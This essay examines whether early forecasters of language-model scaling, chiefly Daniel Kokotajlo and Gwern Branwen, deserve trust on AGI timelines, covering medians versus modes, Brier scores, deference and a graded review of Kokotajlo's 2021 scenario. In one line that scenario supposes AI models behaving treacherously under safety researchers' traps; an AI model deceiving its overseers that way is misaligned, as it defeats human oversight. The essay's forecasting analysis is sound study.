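# Trusting early language-model forecasters on AGI timelines

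## What does it mean to trust a forecaster on AGI because of earlier successes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Estimates of when it will arrive differ widely, and nobody can confirm one until AGI arrives. People deciding which estimate to believe need some other sign of reliability, and an obvious one is whether the forecaster has been right about AI before.

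Much of the discussion has centred on Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it year by year, assuming each time that the earlier years had happened as he described. By 2025 the story looked surprisingly close to events. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then qualified this by listing errors. Alexander was hardly neutral, since he had helped to write the sequel, but *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) also rated over half of the predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct.

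*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 story, describes a path to superhuman AI within a few years and says it was informed partly by "previous forecasting successes". In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how far the accuracy of the 2021 story should move her towards thinking he is right in general. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said.

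### Language models and scaling

The 2021 story was mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and its basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. In training, a computer feeds it passages, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters to make those words more probable. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text. Developers can then train it further to answer questions, to work through a problem in writing before answering, or to operate other software over many steps. A model that operates software this way is usually called an "agent".

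Scaling means improving such a model by using more computation, data and parameters while leaving the basic method largely unchanged. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that training GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many.

The early forecasters are the few people who said publicly between 2019 and 2021 that larger language models would keep improving. A casual observer of the models at the time had little reason to agree. Alexander recalls that a model in 2021 would ramble on from whatever text a user gave it and could not hold a conversation, and that it took some effort to make one add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time.

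Kokotajlo's contribution was to guess what developers would do with bigger models. He told Collier that he kept asking what the obvious next step was. A program that predicts text can learn to generate it, which makes a chatbot possible. A chatbot can write notes to itself while working out an answer, a technique now known as chain of thought. Several copies can then call on one another and review each other's work. All of these steps fell short of AGI and lay within five years of the date of writing.

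### Timelines, medians and modes

An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. People usually reduce it to one year, commonly the median or the mode, which give different answers. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and the mode is the single most likely year.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 18 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 9 per cent in 2030, and spreads the other 45 per cent over later decades and the possibility that it never comes. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, the year the running total passes 50 per cent. Most AGI timelines have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late. A member of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, gave another reason in reply to a reader. The group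 projects that growth in computing power and the research workforce will slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

The difference between a forecaster's most likely year and median has caused confusion. *AI 2027* is named after the year its authors then considered most likely. Alexander explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that the team kept the scenario's original date partly because changing it would have been annoying. Months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians and model outputs and reported that the apocalypse had been delayed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, but by less than the comparison implied. A reader who believed "AGI in 2027" in April 2025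 because they trusted Kokotajlo would have adopted a date that he himself thought AGI would more likely than not miss.

A timeline forecast needs a clearly defined event as well as a clearly defined statistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that people use "timelines" to mean the wait until a certain capability, until some effect on the physical world, or until humans can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The project also tracks a narrower milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without any AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the narrower milestone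 would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and put the chance of the broader one before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Someone who hears only "2027" cannot tell which milestone to expect.

### Scoring a forecaster

There are standard ways to score a forecaster's probabilities. One is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events she called 70 per cent likely happen. Another is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

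Three people forecast ten yes-or-no questions, five of which turn out "yes". Each person's score is their average squared error, so lower is better. Anna says 50 per cent every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which answers will be "yes", and she scores 0.25. Ben says 80 per cent on five of the questions, of which four turn out "yes", and 20 per cent on the other five, of which one does. He is just as well calibrated as Anna, but eight of his squared errors are 0.04 and two are 0.64, so he scores 0.16. Carla leans the same way as Ben on every question but always says 100 per cent or 0 per cent. Her squared error is 0 on eight questions and 1 on the other two, so she scores 0.20, which is worse than Ben only because she was overconfident.

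No such number exists for the 2021 scenario, because Kokotajlo wrote it as a story. He told Collier that he had never been confident of everything in it, and he could not have been, since a story that makes ten independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance, comes true in full about one time in nine. A grader can reasonably mark each claim afterwards as right, wrong or somewhere between, but cannot tell from those marks whether the author's confidence was well placed.

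AGI forecasts often come with probabilities, but they concern a single event. A forecaster who says "50 per cent by the end of 2030" will get a Brier score of 0.25 on that question whether or not AGI has arrived by then. To judge her reliability, we have to look at her answers to other questions, which is why forecasts about chatbots and chips are relevant to beliefs about AGI.

### Deference and persuasion

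Someone who shortens her AGI timeline because she is convinced by the reasoning in *AI 2027* about AI systems speeding up AI research has been persuaded. If she shortens it because Kokotajlo believes that reasoning and he was right last time, she is deferring to him. A track record bears directly only on deference, because the strength of an argument depends on its premises and logic, whoever makes it.

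In practice, it is hard to separate trusting a forecaster's record from being persuaded by their arguments. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, observed that a listener who hears "AGI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may think she is weighing the reasons when she is really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. She has probably not heard the counterarguments, and she may not be able to tell a good technical reason from a bad one. This seems right, and it means that many people who say an argument persuaded them are relying on somebody's record without noticing. Another commenter distinguished two kinds of deference, adopting a person's probability and shifting towards it. The second is more useful. A reader who starts at 10 per cent for AGI by 2030 and hears 50 per cent from someone she respects might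 sensibly end up at 20 or 30.

Most people who have to plan around AGI, such as a civil servant or a student choosing a degree, will never have the months it takes to form their own view of when it will arrive. That requires some understanding of how developers train models, how fast computing power is growing and what might limit that growth, and how much of AI research a machine could take over. But they can still choose whom to rely on. One option is to defer to a panel instead of a single forecaster, by adopting the panel's median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on one such panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others.

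A good general forecasting record doesn't settle whether someone should be trusted on AGI. Superforecasters are generalists who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. This makes a record of forecasting AI itself look like a more attractive basis for trust.

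### From a correct forecast to an AGI date

Trusting an early forecaster's AGI timeline because of an earlier success takes five steps:

1. The earlier forecast was correct.
2. It was hard to make at the time.
3. Its success shows skill.
4. That skill extends to forecasting the date of AGI.
5. Other people should therefore move their own timelines towards this person's.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A correct forecast may have been easy to make, in which case it is little evidence of its author's skill. Difficulty depends on what informed people expected at the time, which is hard to reconstruct. The grader of the 2021 scenario tried, rating each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), largely by intuition. A difficult forecast may also have come true by luck. If enough people publish bold stories about the future, a few will match events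 by chance, and people will remember only those. Kokotajlo told Collier that he credited reasoning for the sequence of developments, but felt he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The years matter most for an AGI timeline, because it is a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

A forecaster's proven skill does not by itself make her AGI date reliable, for two reasons. The first is that small errors compound over a longer range. If some quantity grows fourfold a year and she assumes threefold, her figure is too low by a factor of 1.8 after two years and about 18 after ten. The second is that the forecast may involve a larger change. When Collier pressed him, Kokotajlo said that *AI 2027* looked fewer years ahead than the 2021 story had, but further in technological change. The earlier story ran from text predictors to agents. The later one requires very large groups of agents working together,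 models that keep learning while in use, new architectures, and then an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027, and considers its own task the larger departure from anything on record.

Since 2021 the time left to forecast has shrunk, but the size of the change being forecast has not shrunk in the same way. When Kokotajlo wrote the first scenario, his median for AGI was about 2029, and the scenario stopped in 2026. A forecast made in November 2026 about 2027 covers a shorter range than most of what he got right. But the size of the change can make even a very short forecast wrong. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues had run their model with each member's assumptions. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent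 chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then published estimates from which the group derived a factor of 1.7. The group had underestimated the speedup, so the error hardly supports people who expect AGI to take decades, but the group's AGI dates depend on forecasting that same speedup.

Collier and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much the size of a predicted change should count against a forecast. Collier held that the further a prediction departs from anything in human history, the more sceptical she should be. Kokotajlo accepted that an improbable claim needs more evidence, but thought people were bad at telling which claims are improbable. He argued that economists who rule out growth above 10 per cent a year would, by the same reasoning, have ruled out the growth of the last two centuries.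 Collier replied that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict no industrial revolution in one's own lifetime. Both points are sound, but a record of accurate near-term forecasts cannot decide between them, because forecasters can earn one entirely in years when no change of that size occurs.

When a reader moves their own timeline towards the forecaster's, the most common risk is probably counting the same evidence twice. A reader who has already accepted the argument of *AI 2027* should not shift again by the full amount on learning that its lead author believes it, since his belief rests largely on that argument. The same applies to a reader who hears a date from several friends who all got it from him. The 2022 forum post raised the same concern. People were treating one another's timelines as independent, but its author suspected that nearly all of them came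 from the same ten or so people.

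## What did Gwern Branwen, Dario Amodei and others say about scaling before it was widely accepted?

In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 surprised most people who followed AI by how well it wrote. They disagreed about whether a much larger model of the same kind would be much better, or whether the gains would level off and further progress would need a new design. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for new designs.

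Part of the disagreement was about a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −log p. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. OpenAI's researchers found that the average loss follows a power law in the computation used for training. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings the fit was:

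L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is computation in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. By this formula, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10 per cent. A curve like this can hold for a long time and then bend, and in 2019 nobody knew where this one would bend.

People also disagreed about what a lower loss would mean for a model's abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, which says that errors fall as a power law of computation, from a strong version, which says that new cognitive abilities emerge as errors fall. They argue that evidence could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Much of what the early believers in scaling wrote didn't specify this either.

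### OpenAI's bet

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a research leader at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best evidence that he foresaw GPT-3's success is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which he, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. GPT-3's loss was roughly what the paper's formulas implied. The paper also acknowledged that two of its formulas contradicted each other when extended to about a trillion parameters, so something had to change by that scale.

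Amodei usually gets credit for more than this. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that Amodei had predicted that adding more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out. Yudkowsky said Amodei had clearly called it in advance, but didn't quote him. The January 2020 paper can't support the claim about GPT-2, because GPT-2 had come out a year earlier.

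Outsiders could see what OpenAI was doing. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen named Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as people who believed in scaling when Google Brain and DeepMind did not. Gwern also quoted Sutskever from the summer of 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Sutskever's statement predates GPT-3, but it is hard to say what could have proved it wrong.

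OpenAI's leaders took scaling seriously enough to spend around $5 million training GPT-3, but we can infer little from that about how confident they were. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's own methods, so it had little to lose if scaling failed. People sensibly take bets like that at well under even odds. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled in 2022 that in internal discussions he had given at least a 25 per cent chance to language models scaling as well as they did, and that some colleagues were more confident. He added that he did not expect this to convince anyone else much, which seems right, since nobody outside OpenAI could check the number.

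Forethought reports that Amodei and Sutskever both later said that the discovery of the scaling laws led them to increase the size of their models dramatically. This fits the 2020 paper, but it is a recollection by people who turned out to be right. It also suggests that much of their conviction came from measurements, which makes the forecast less of a leap than Yudkowsky's description implies. Amodei can fairly claim that he published a correct forecast of loss and committed money early, but neither shows how well calibrated he was, which matters for judging his later AGI dates.

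### Gwern's argument

Gwern wrote his essay after GPT-3 came out in May 2020. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Its loss had stayed on the scaling curve. It could also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

The argument starts with how well a model predicts text, which Gwern measured in bits per character. A model guessing at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines at a time. People doing the same task need about 0.7.

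Gwern argued that the seemingly small remaining gap contains most of what we call intelligence. Suppose a model does not understand pronouns and guesses at random whether a woman called Janelle is "he" or "she". This adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its average prediction error, because so little of the text depends on the pronoun. Failing to keep track of which characters in a story are dead adds even less. A model can remove these last errors only by being right about the things the text describes. If it could predict any text as well as a person, including exam answers and arguments, it would be hard to say what it failed to understand.

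Gwern answered the objection that a larger model might just have memorised more by arguing that neural networks find the easiest solution that works, and that the easiest solution changes with scale. A network can memorise a few sums but not all the sums on the internet, so with enough data a general method of addition becomes the easier way to predict the answers. A small network may not have room for the general method.

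Gwern had known for years the argument that text prediction could lead to intelligence, but he didn't find it convincing. He said it felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know several methods that would be intelligent if run on a computer larger than the universe, and text prediction could have been another. It might have needed more text than exists, or the models might have kept absorbing trivia forever. GPT-3 changed his mind because it made progress at a price that somebody had actually paid. He thought models with trillions of parameters were now worth trying, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. He also thought text prediction was a big part of the route to AGI, but not all of it.

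He also used the formula to estimate that another thousandfold increase in computation would reduce the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. He said he didn't know what a model like that would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

This calculation contains a mistake that weakens his own case. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. But 3.3 is in bits, and GPT-3's 1.73 appears to be in nats, the unit that uses natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss actually fell by about a quarter. If that was enough to produce everything new in GPT-3, a further fall of 28 per cent should have looked even more promising than he thought.

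### What Gwern expected before GPT-3

By his own account, Gwern had guessed that OpenAI's next model after GPT-2 would have closer to 100 billion parameters. He thought the performance of other companies' large models released after GPT-2 showed the curves starting to bend, despite the results in the scaling papers. He also thought it might be hard to justify going further once models reached 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the scale they did.

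Gwern did not foresee GPT-3, though some people cite him as having done so. He deserves credit for changing his mind quickly and publicly when many researchers thought the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that nobody had trained another model with more than 17 billion parameters. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Many did change their approach, and according to a 2025 note on the same page, the arms race roughly happened too.

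Gwern named people who had been right much earlier. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s, and that AI would advance much faster once researchers could afford the hardware. Gwern remarked that the progress of the 2010s was easy to predict if you listened to the right people, which is true, but you would have had to know in 2010 who they were.

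At least one reader used similar reasoning to predict when AGI would arrive. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) looks back on a 2020 forecast that AGI would arrive within one to three years. The forecast rested partly on Gwern's maxim that you can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In 2020, people kept announcing things GPT-3 could not do, and others kept finding prompts with which it could do them. The maxim is sound, but it isn't evidence that a model has any particular ability.

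### Forecasting abilities from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), tried to quantify the abilities that Gwern had left open. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero and the best possible performance as one. He plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss and extended the trends both as straight lines and as S-curves that flatten near the top. He then used a scaling law to estimate how much computation each loss would require and how much that would cost.

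GPT-3's performance was in line with the trend from smaller models. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices, and that they would become more likely than not with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more. He estimated that better software and five to ten years of cheaper hardware would reduce the cost of that larger increase to between $1 billion and $10 billion. He thought a model with such scores could fairly easily automate customer service and much of the work of a personal assistant, but probably not most of the economy.

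The weak point of Finnveden's forecast was arithmetic. Small models were very bad at it and larger ones improved very fast, as also happened with unscrambling words. Finnveden suspected that these were narrow tasks with a trick to them, and he did not extend their trends as straight lines. If the abilities that matter for AGI behave like arithmetic, a smooth average over many benchmarks gives little warning of them. His forecast was still much easier to check than Gwern's, because he tied it to computation instead of dates and could put each new model on the same graphs. He followed it up in later posts.

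The blogger nostalgebraist, who had run a chatbot on several sizes of GPT model and read tens of thousands of samples, made the most detailed skeptical case. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he accepted most of the argument for scaling. He agreed that the loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the limit, and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that any affordable increase in size would make models noticeably more intelligent.

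He forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at sounding as though they reasoned, but would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities.

The case rested on doubt about what OpenAI's tests had measured. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on the task. Small models might therefore already have had the abilities. For example, no model can learn French from 100 pairs of translated sentences, so GPT-3 must have learned it in training. Experiments by another writer, janus, suggested that the examples mostly showed that the user wanted a translation. A larger model's higher score could then reflect both greater ability and more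 success at inferring the intended task.

Nostalgebraist wrote this in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with notes saying he no longer fully endorsed all of it. In one note, he withdrew his claim that nobody knew how GPT models would do under a fairer test, because a paper from March 2021 had described such a test. In another, he said he had not known about BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, when he claimed that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow. BIG-Bench's organisers had shown four examples in May 2021, and in two of them performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

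His prediction about reasoning was wrong, because reasoning became one of the things language models do best. This only partly supports scaling in the narrow sense of making models larger, since developers also got much of the improvement by training models to work through problems in writing. His point about testing holds up better, because a benchmark score still depends partly on how the tester prompts the model.

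Few people published a skeptical forecast like nostalgebraist's. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post from January 2022, mentions many optimistic posts about scaling and only his on the skeptical side. When nearly everyone in a community makes the same forecast, its success does little to show which of them to trust.

### Gwern's forecasts for 2023 and 2024

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* set out what he expected over the next two years. By then he was forecasting in advance, and in more detail than in 2020. He later graded many of these predictions himself, and the verdicts below are his own.

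| Forecast in May 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong, and the most important error |
| Models will keep gaining from reasoning in writing and from training on their own best answers | Still gaining in 2025 |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did |
| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely true |
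| The largest image models will resist images designed to fool them | Not proven by 2025; researchers had moved on |
| Models that train continuously will keep learning without special methods | Supported by research, but not yet used in practice |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may or may not generalise remarkably | Unknown, because Google redirected DeepMind to chatbots |
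| Simpler networks may replace attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another | Still plausible, but inferior and not used in practice |
| At least one development will take everyone by surprise | ChatGPT |

He left other items unmarked. He expected video generation to be the next problem solved and $10 million training runs to become ordinary. Both were good predictions. He also expected no major progress in self-driving cars, which looks doubtful at best, since Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by 2024.

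His forecast about cautious companies failed because OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after he wrote. He excuses the failure on the grounds that nobody can predict a shock of that kind. He also counts ChatGPT as the surprise that fulfilled the last forecast in the table. That forecast was close to certain anyway, because two years in a fast-moving field will nearly always bring something unexpected. The forecast about Gato's successor could not have failed.

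The list is still respectable without those two. Gwern was better at predicting what models would be able to do than what companies would do with them. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario depended heavily on guessing what developers would try next, so his and Gwern's successes are evidence of somewhat different skills, both of which are needed to forecast when AGI will arrive.

Gwern gave almost no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the list. He was also wary of predicting timing over short periods. He expected most of the things his readers were imagining to happen within 10 to 20 years, but not within two, because something as minor as a bug or a key employee leaving could delay them. He thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set back chip production by years and so rule out AGI in 2029.

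### Do unscored predictions count?

Yudkowsky praised Amodei during a debate with Christiano about how suddenly AGI would arrive. He credited only a few people with correct bold predictions about AI. One was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for predicting that deep learning would work at all and then that he could master Go. Yudkowsky also thought his own early judgements had held up well. He suggested that Christiano could start building a similar reputation by writing down what he expected from the next five years.

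Jotto999, a pseudonymous commenter who favours scored forecasting, answered that none of this was a meaningful track record. He argued that the claims were too vague to settle and that people had too much freedom to decide afterwards what counted as success. "Log score or it didn't happen," he wrote. A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it can't be calculated for someone who never stated a probability.

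Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that Jotto999 applied this rule to only one side. Jotto999 had approvingly shared an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that Yudkowsky had a bad track record, even though Garfinkel also relied on unscored statements. Bensinger disliked the narrow definition as well. He said that under it, neither Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry nor his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C would count toward his track record, and that track records would then be only a small part of the evidence about whom to trust.

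Jotto999 replied that he had not called Garfinkel's criticism a proper track record either. He argued that when someone without scored forecasts advertises his successes, it is reasonable to point to his failures. He also accepted that bets are some evidence, though weaker than a long series of scored forecasts.

Bensinger is right that the same standard has to apply to successes and failures. Anyone who counts Gwern's quick recognition of GPT-3's importance should also count his belief a few months earlier that the curves were bending. Jotto999 is right that without probabilities, we can't tell how much a correct call favours one forecaster over another. Suppose one of Christiano's more confident colleagues had given scaling a 75 per cent chance, compared with Christiano's 25. GPT-3's success would then favour the colleague by a factor of three. If the colleague had said 30 per cent, it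 would hardly favour either of them.

Christiano also complained that if two people expect the same things from the next five years, neither should later claim the results as a victory over the other, even if both gave numerical forecasts. He kept asking Yudkowsky for questions on which they disagreed, and found it hard to get any. GPT-3 is a reasonably good test case by this standard, because many researchers had expected scaling to stop producing gains. It is less useful for choosing among people who all expected the gains to continue.

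In the predictions that Yudkowsky praised, Hassabis and Amodei were forecasting the success of projects they were helping to run. They had better information than outsiders and could make the forecasts come true through their own work. Their predictions are good evidence that they understood their own technology, but nobody running one project has the same control over when AGI arrives.

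## How accurate was Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026?

When Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and had no project of his own that could make his predictions come true. OpenAI hired him a year later. He wrote the story for a workshop on vignettes, which are short imagined histories of the future. He thought most serious discussion of AI was too abstract, and that even the stories he liked lacked dates and numbers. He also distrusted the usual way of writing stories, which is to choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. He instead wrote his a year at a time, which made him ask at each point what would really happen next.

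The method has weaknesses. An early reader suspected that the one-year steps affected the dates, since an author working in two-year steps might tell much the same story over twice as long. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made a lot up, and that he sometimes kept an implausible development because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a more accurate story from 2021 with as much detail. One reader spent half an hour on a rival list of predictions, in which models would start using web browsers in 2022 and be able to pass the American bar exam in 2023. Both happened, though separate predictions are easier to get right than a connected story.

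### The story

For 2022, Kokotajlo described models about the size of GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text. Companies would train them further as chatbots, which would be "fun to talk to but erratic". Programmers would start to build what he called bureaucracies, systems in which many calls to a language model each do part of a job.

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2023 the largest models would have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He expected "insane" hype and enough revenue to cover the training costs within about a year, though most of the new apps wouldn't work yet.

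He expected a lull in 2024. Companies would refine the models they had, and the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Models that wrote notes to themselves would tend to drift off task and end up producing gibberish. The hype would fade and the chip shortage would begin to ease, while China and the United States fought a "full-on chip battle". Governments, political campaigns and technology companies would use language models for propaganda and censorship on a large scale.

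The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. Developers would lose interest in making models bigger and focus on "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs", before they answered. AI safety researchers would set traps to see whether models behaved treacherously, and would get confusing results.

Kokotajlo wrote of 2026 that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." He predicted that assistants would do serious economic work and also play video games with their users. Hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, and the stock market would be in a frenzy over AI, but world economic growth would not have sped up. The internet would have split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

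### The 2025 grading

In February 2025, Jonny Spicer graded the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He listed everything he could reasonably state as a prediction and scored each one 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The scoring took him about an hour. He changed several scores after showing the first version to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project. Lifland had not checked every prediction carefully.

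| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row and the mean scores here are calculated from Spicer's yearly figures. His own totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong leave out two predictions, which may be the two he had overlooked until a language model found them. His mean score of 1.43 would also require three more points than his table contains.

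The corrections make little difference. Just over half of the predictions were right and a fifth were wrong. The decline in accuracy from year to year matters more. The share of wrong predictions rose from one in nine for 2022 to nearly one in three for 2024. Kokotajlo wrote all of them at the same time, so the 2024 predictions were the furthest ahead. They also included most of his political predictions, so distance in time may not fully explain the decline.

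Spicer thought three predictions were especially impressive: the early revenue, the absence of substantially bigger models in 2024 and the size of that year's largest training run. The revenue prediction holds up. Collier notes that by the end of 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. But the prediction was only about revenue, and a company can earn back its training costs and still lose money on staff and running the model.

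The second of Spicer's favourite predictions, that there would be no substantially bigger models in 2024, is much less secure. A year later, Collier counted it as a miss because companies had trained bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. Whether it was one of his best predictions or simply wrong depends on what "substantially bigger" means. His own numbers don't settle this, because he gave the largest models half a trillion parameters in 2023 and predicted nothing substantially bigger in 2024, yet for 2025 he described them as "trillions of parameters big already".

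The prediction about the largest training run is easier to check because it includes a number. Spicer first compared it with a model that took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of Kokotajlo's figure. He then accepted a commenter's correction that xAI's Grok-2 had taken about 3 × 10²⁵, which is within a factor of two of Kokotajlo's figure.

Graders have more freedom with many of the other predictions. "The hype is building" counts as one prediction, and so might a sentence that covers a model's size, cost, training time and share of the world's chips. Kokotajlo also mentioned "Harris' election" in passing while describing 2024. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate, which was far from obvious in 2021, but she lost. One grader might call that a near miss and another might call it wrong.

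*Automating Arb's Big Three Report* provides some evidence on how much graders differ. Spicer had language models score old predictions by Isaac Asimov that people had already scored on the same scale. The scores matched on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and the models were generally harsher. Spicer argues that a Brier score doesn't suit texts like these and that subjective scores can still be informative. That seems fair as long as readers don't give the decimals much weight, since another competent grader could plausibly have given Kokotajlo 1.2 or 1.5.

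Spicer also multiplied each correctness score by the prediction's difficulty, from 1 to 5, to get what he called smartness. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. This measure is flawed because it gives every wrong answer a zero, however wild the prediction, and so doesn't penalize boldness. Someone who makes ten predictions of the highest difficulty and gets two right averages 2.0, the same as someone who lists ten things everybody already knows.

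### The comparison with Asimov

Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, so Kokotajlo seems to have done much better. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

The comparison with science fiction writers has other problems. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he asked Arb Research to grade Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were not famous for being right. Spicer graded Kokotajlo's story when it already had a reputation for accuracy. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions also lacked clear dates, so Arb generally filled in the same author's average. Kokotajlo attached a year to nearly everything, which made his predictions harder to get right.

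The result also depends on which of Asimov's predictions we count. If we leave out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 44 per cent right and Kokotajlo 73 per cent. But on predictions only about what technology would be able to do, Asimov got 11 right and 4 wrong, which is also 73 per cent. In 1964 he correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

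A closer comparison is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. According to Karnofsky, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Kokotajlo did better, but over three years instead of ten.

### Agents and games

Spicer's grading stopped at 2024, so the best evidence on the later years is Kokotajlo's own review in his 2026 interview with Collier. They both thought Kokotajlo had done well on agents and on the shift towards models that run longer before answering.

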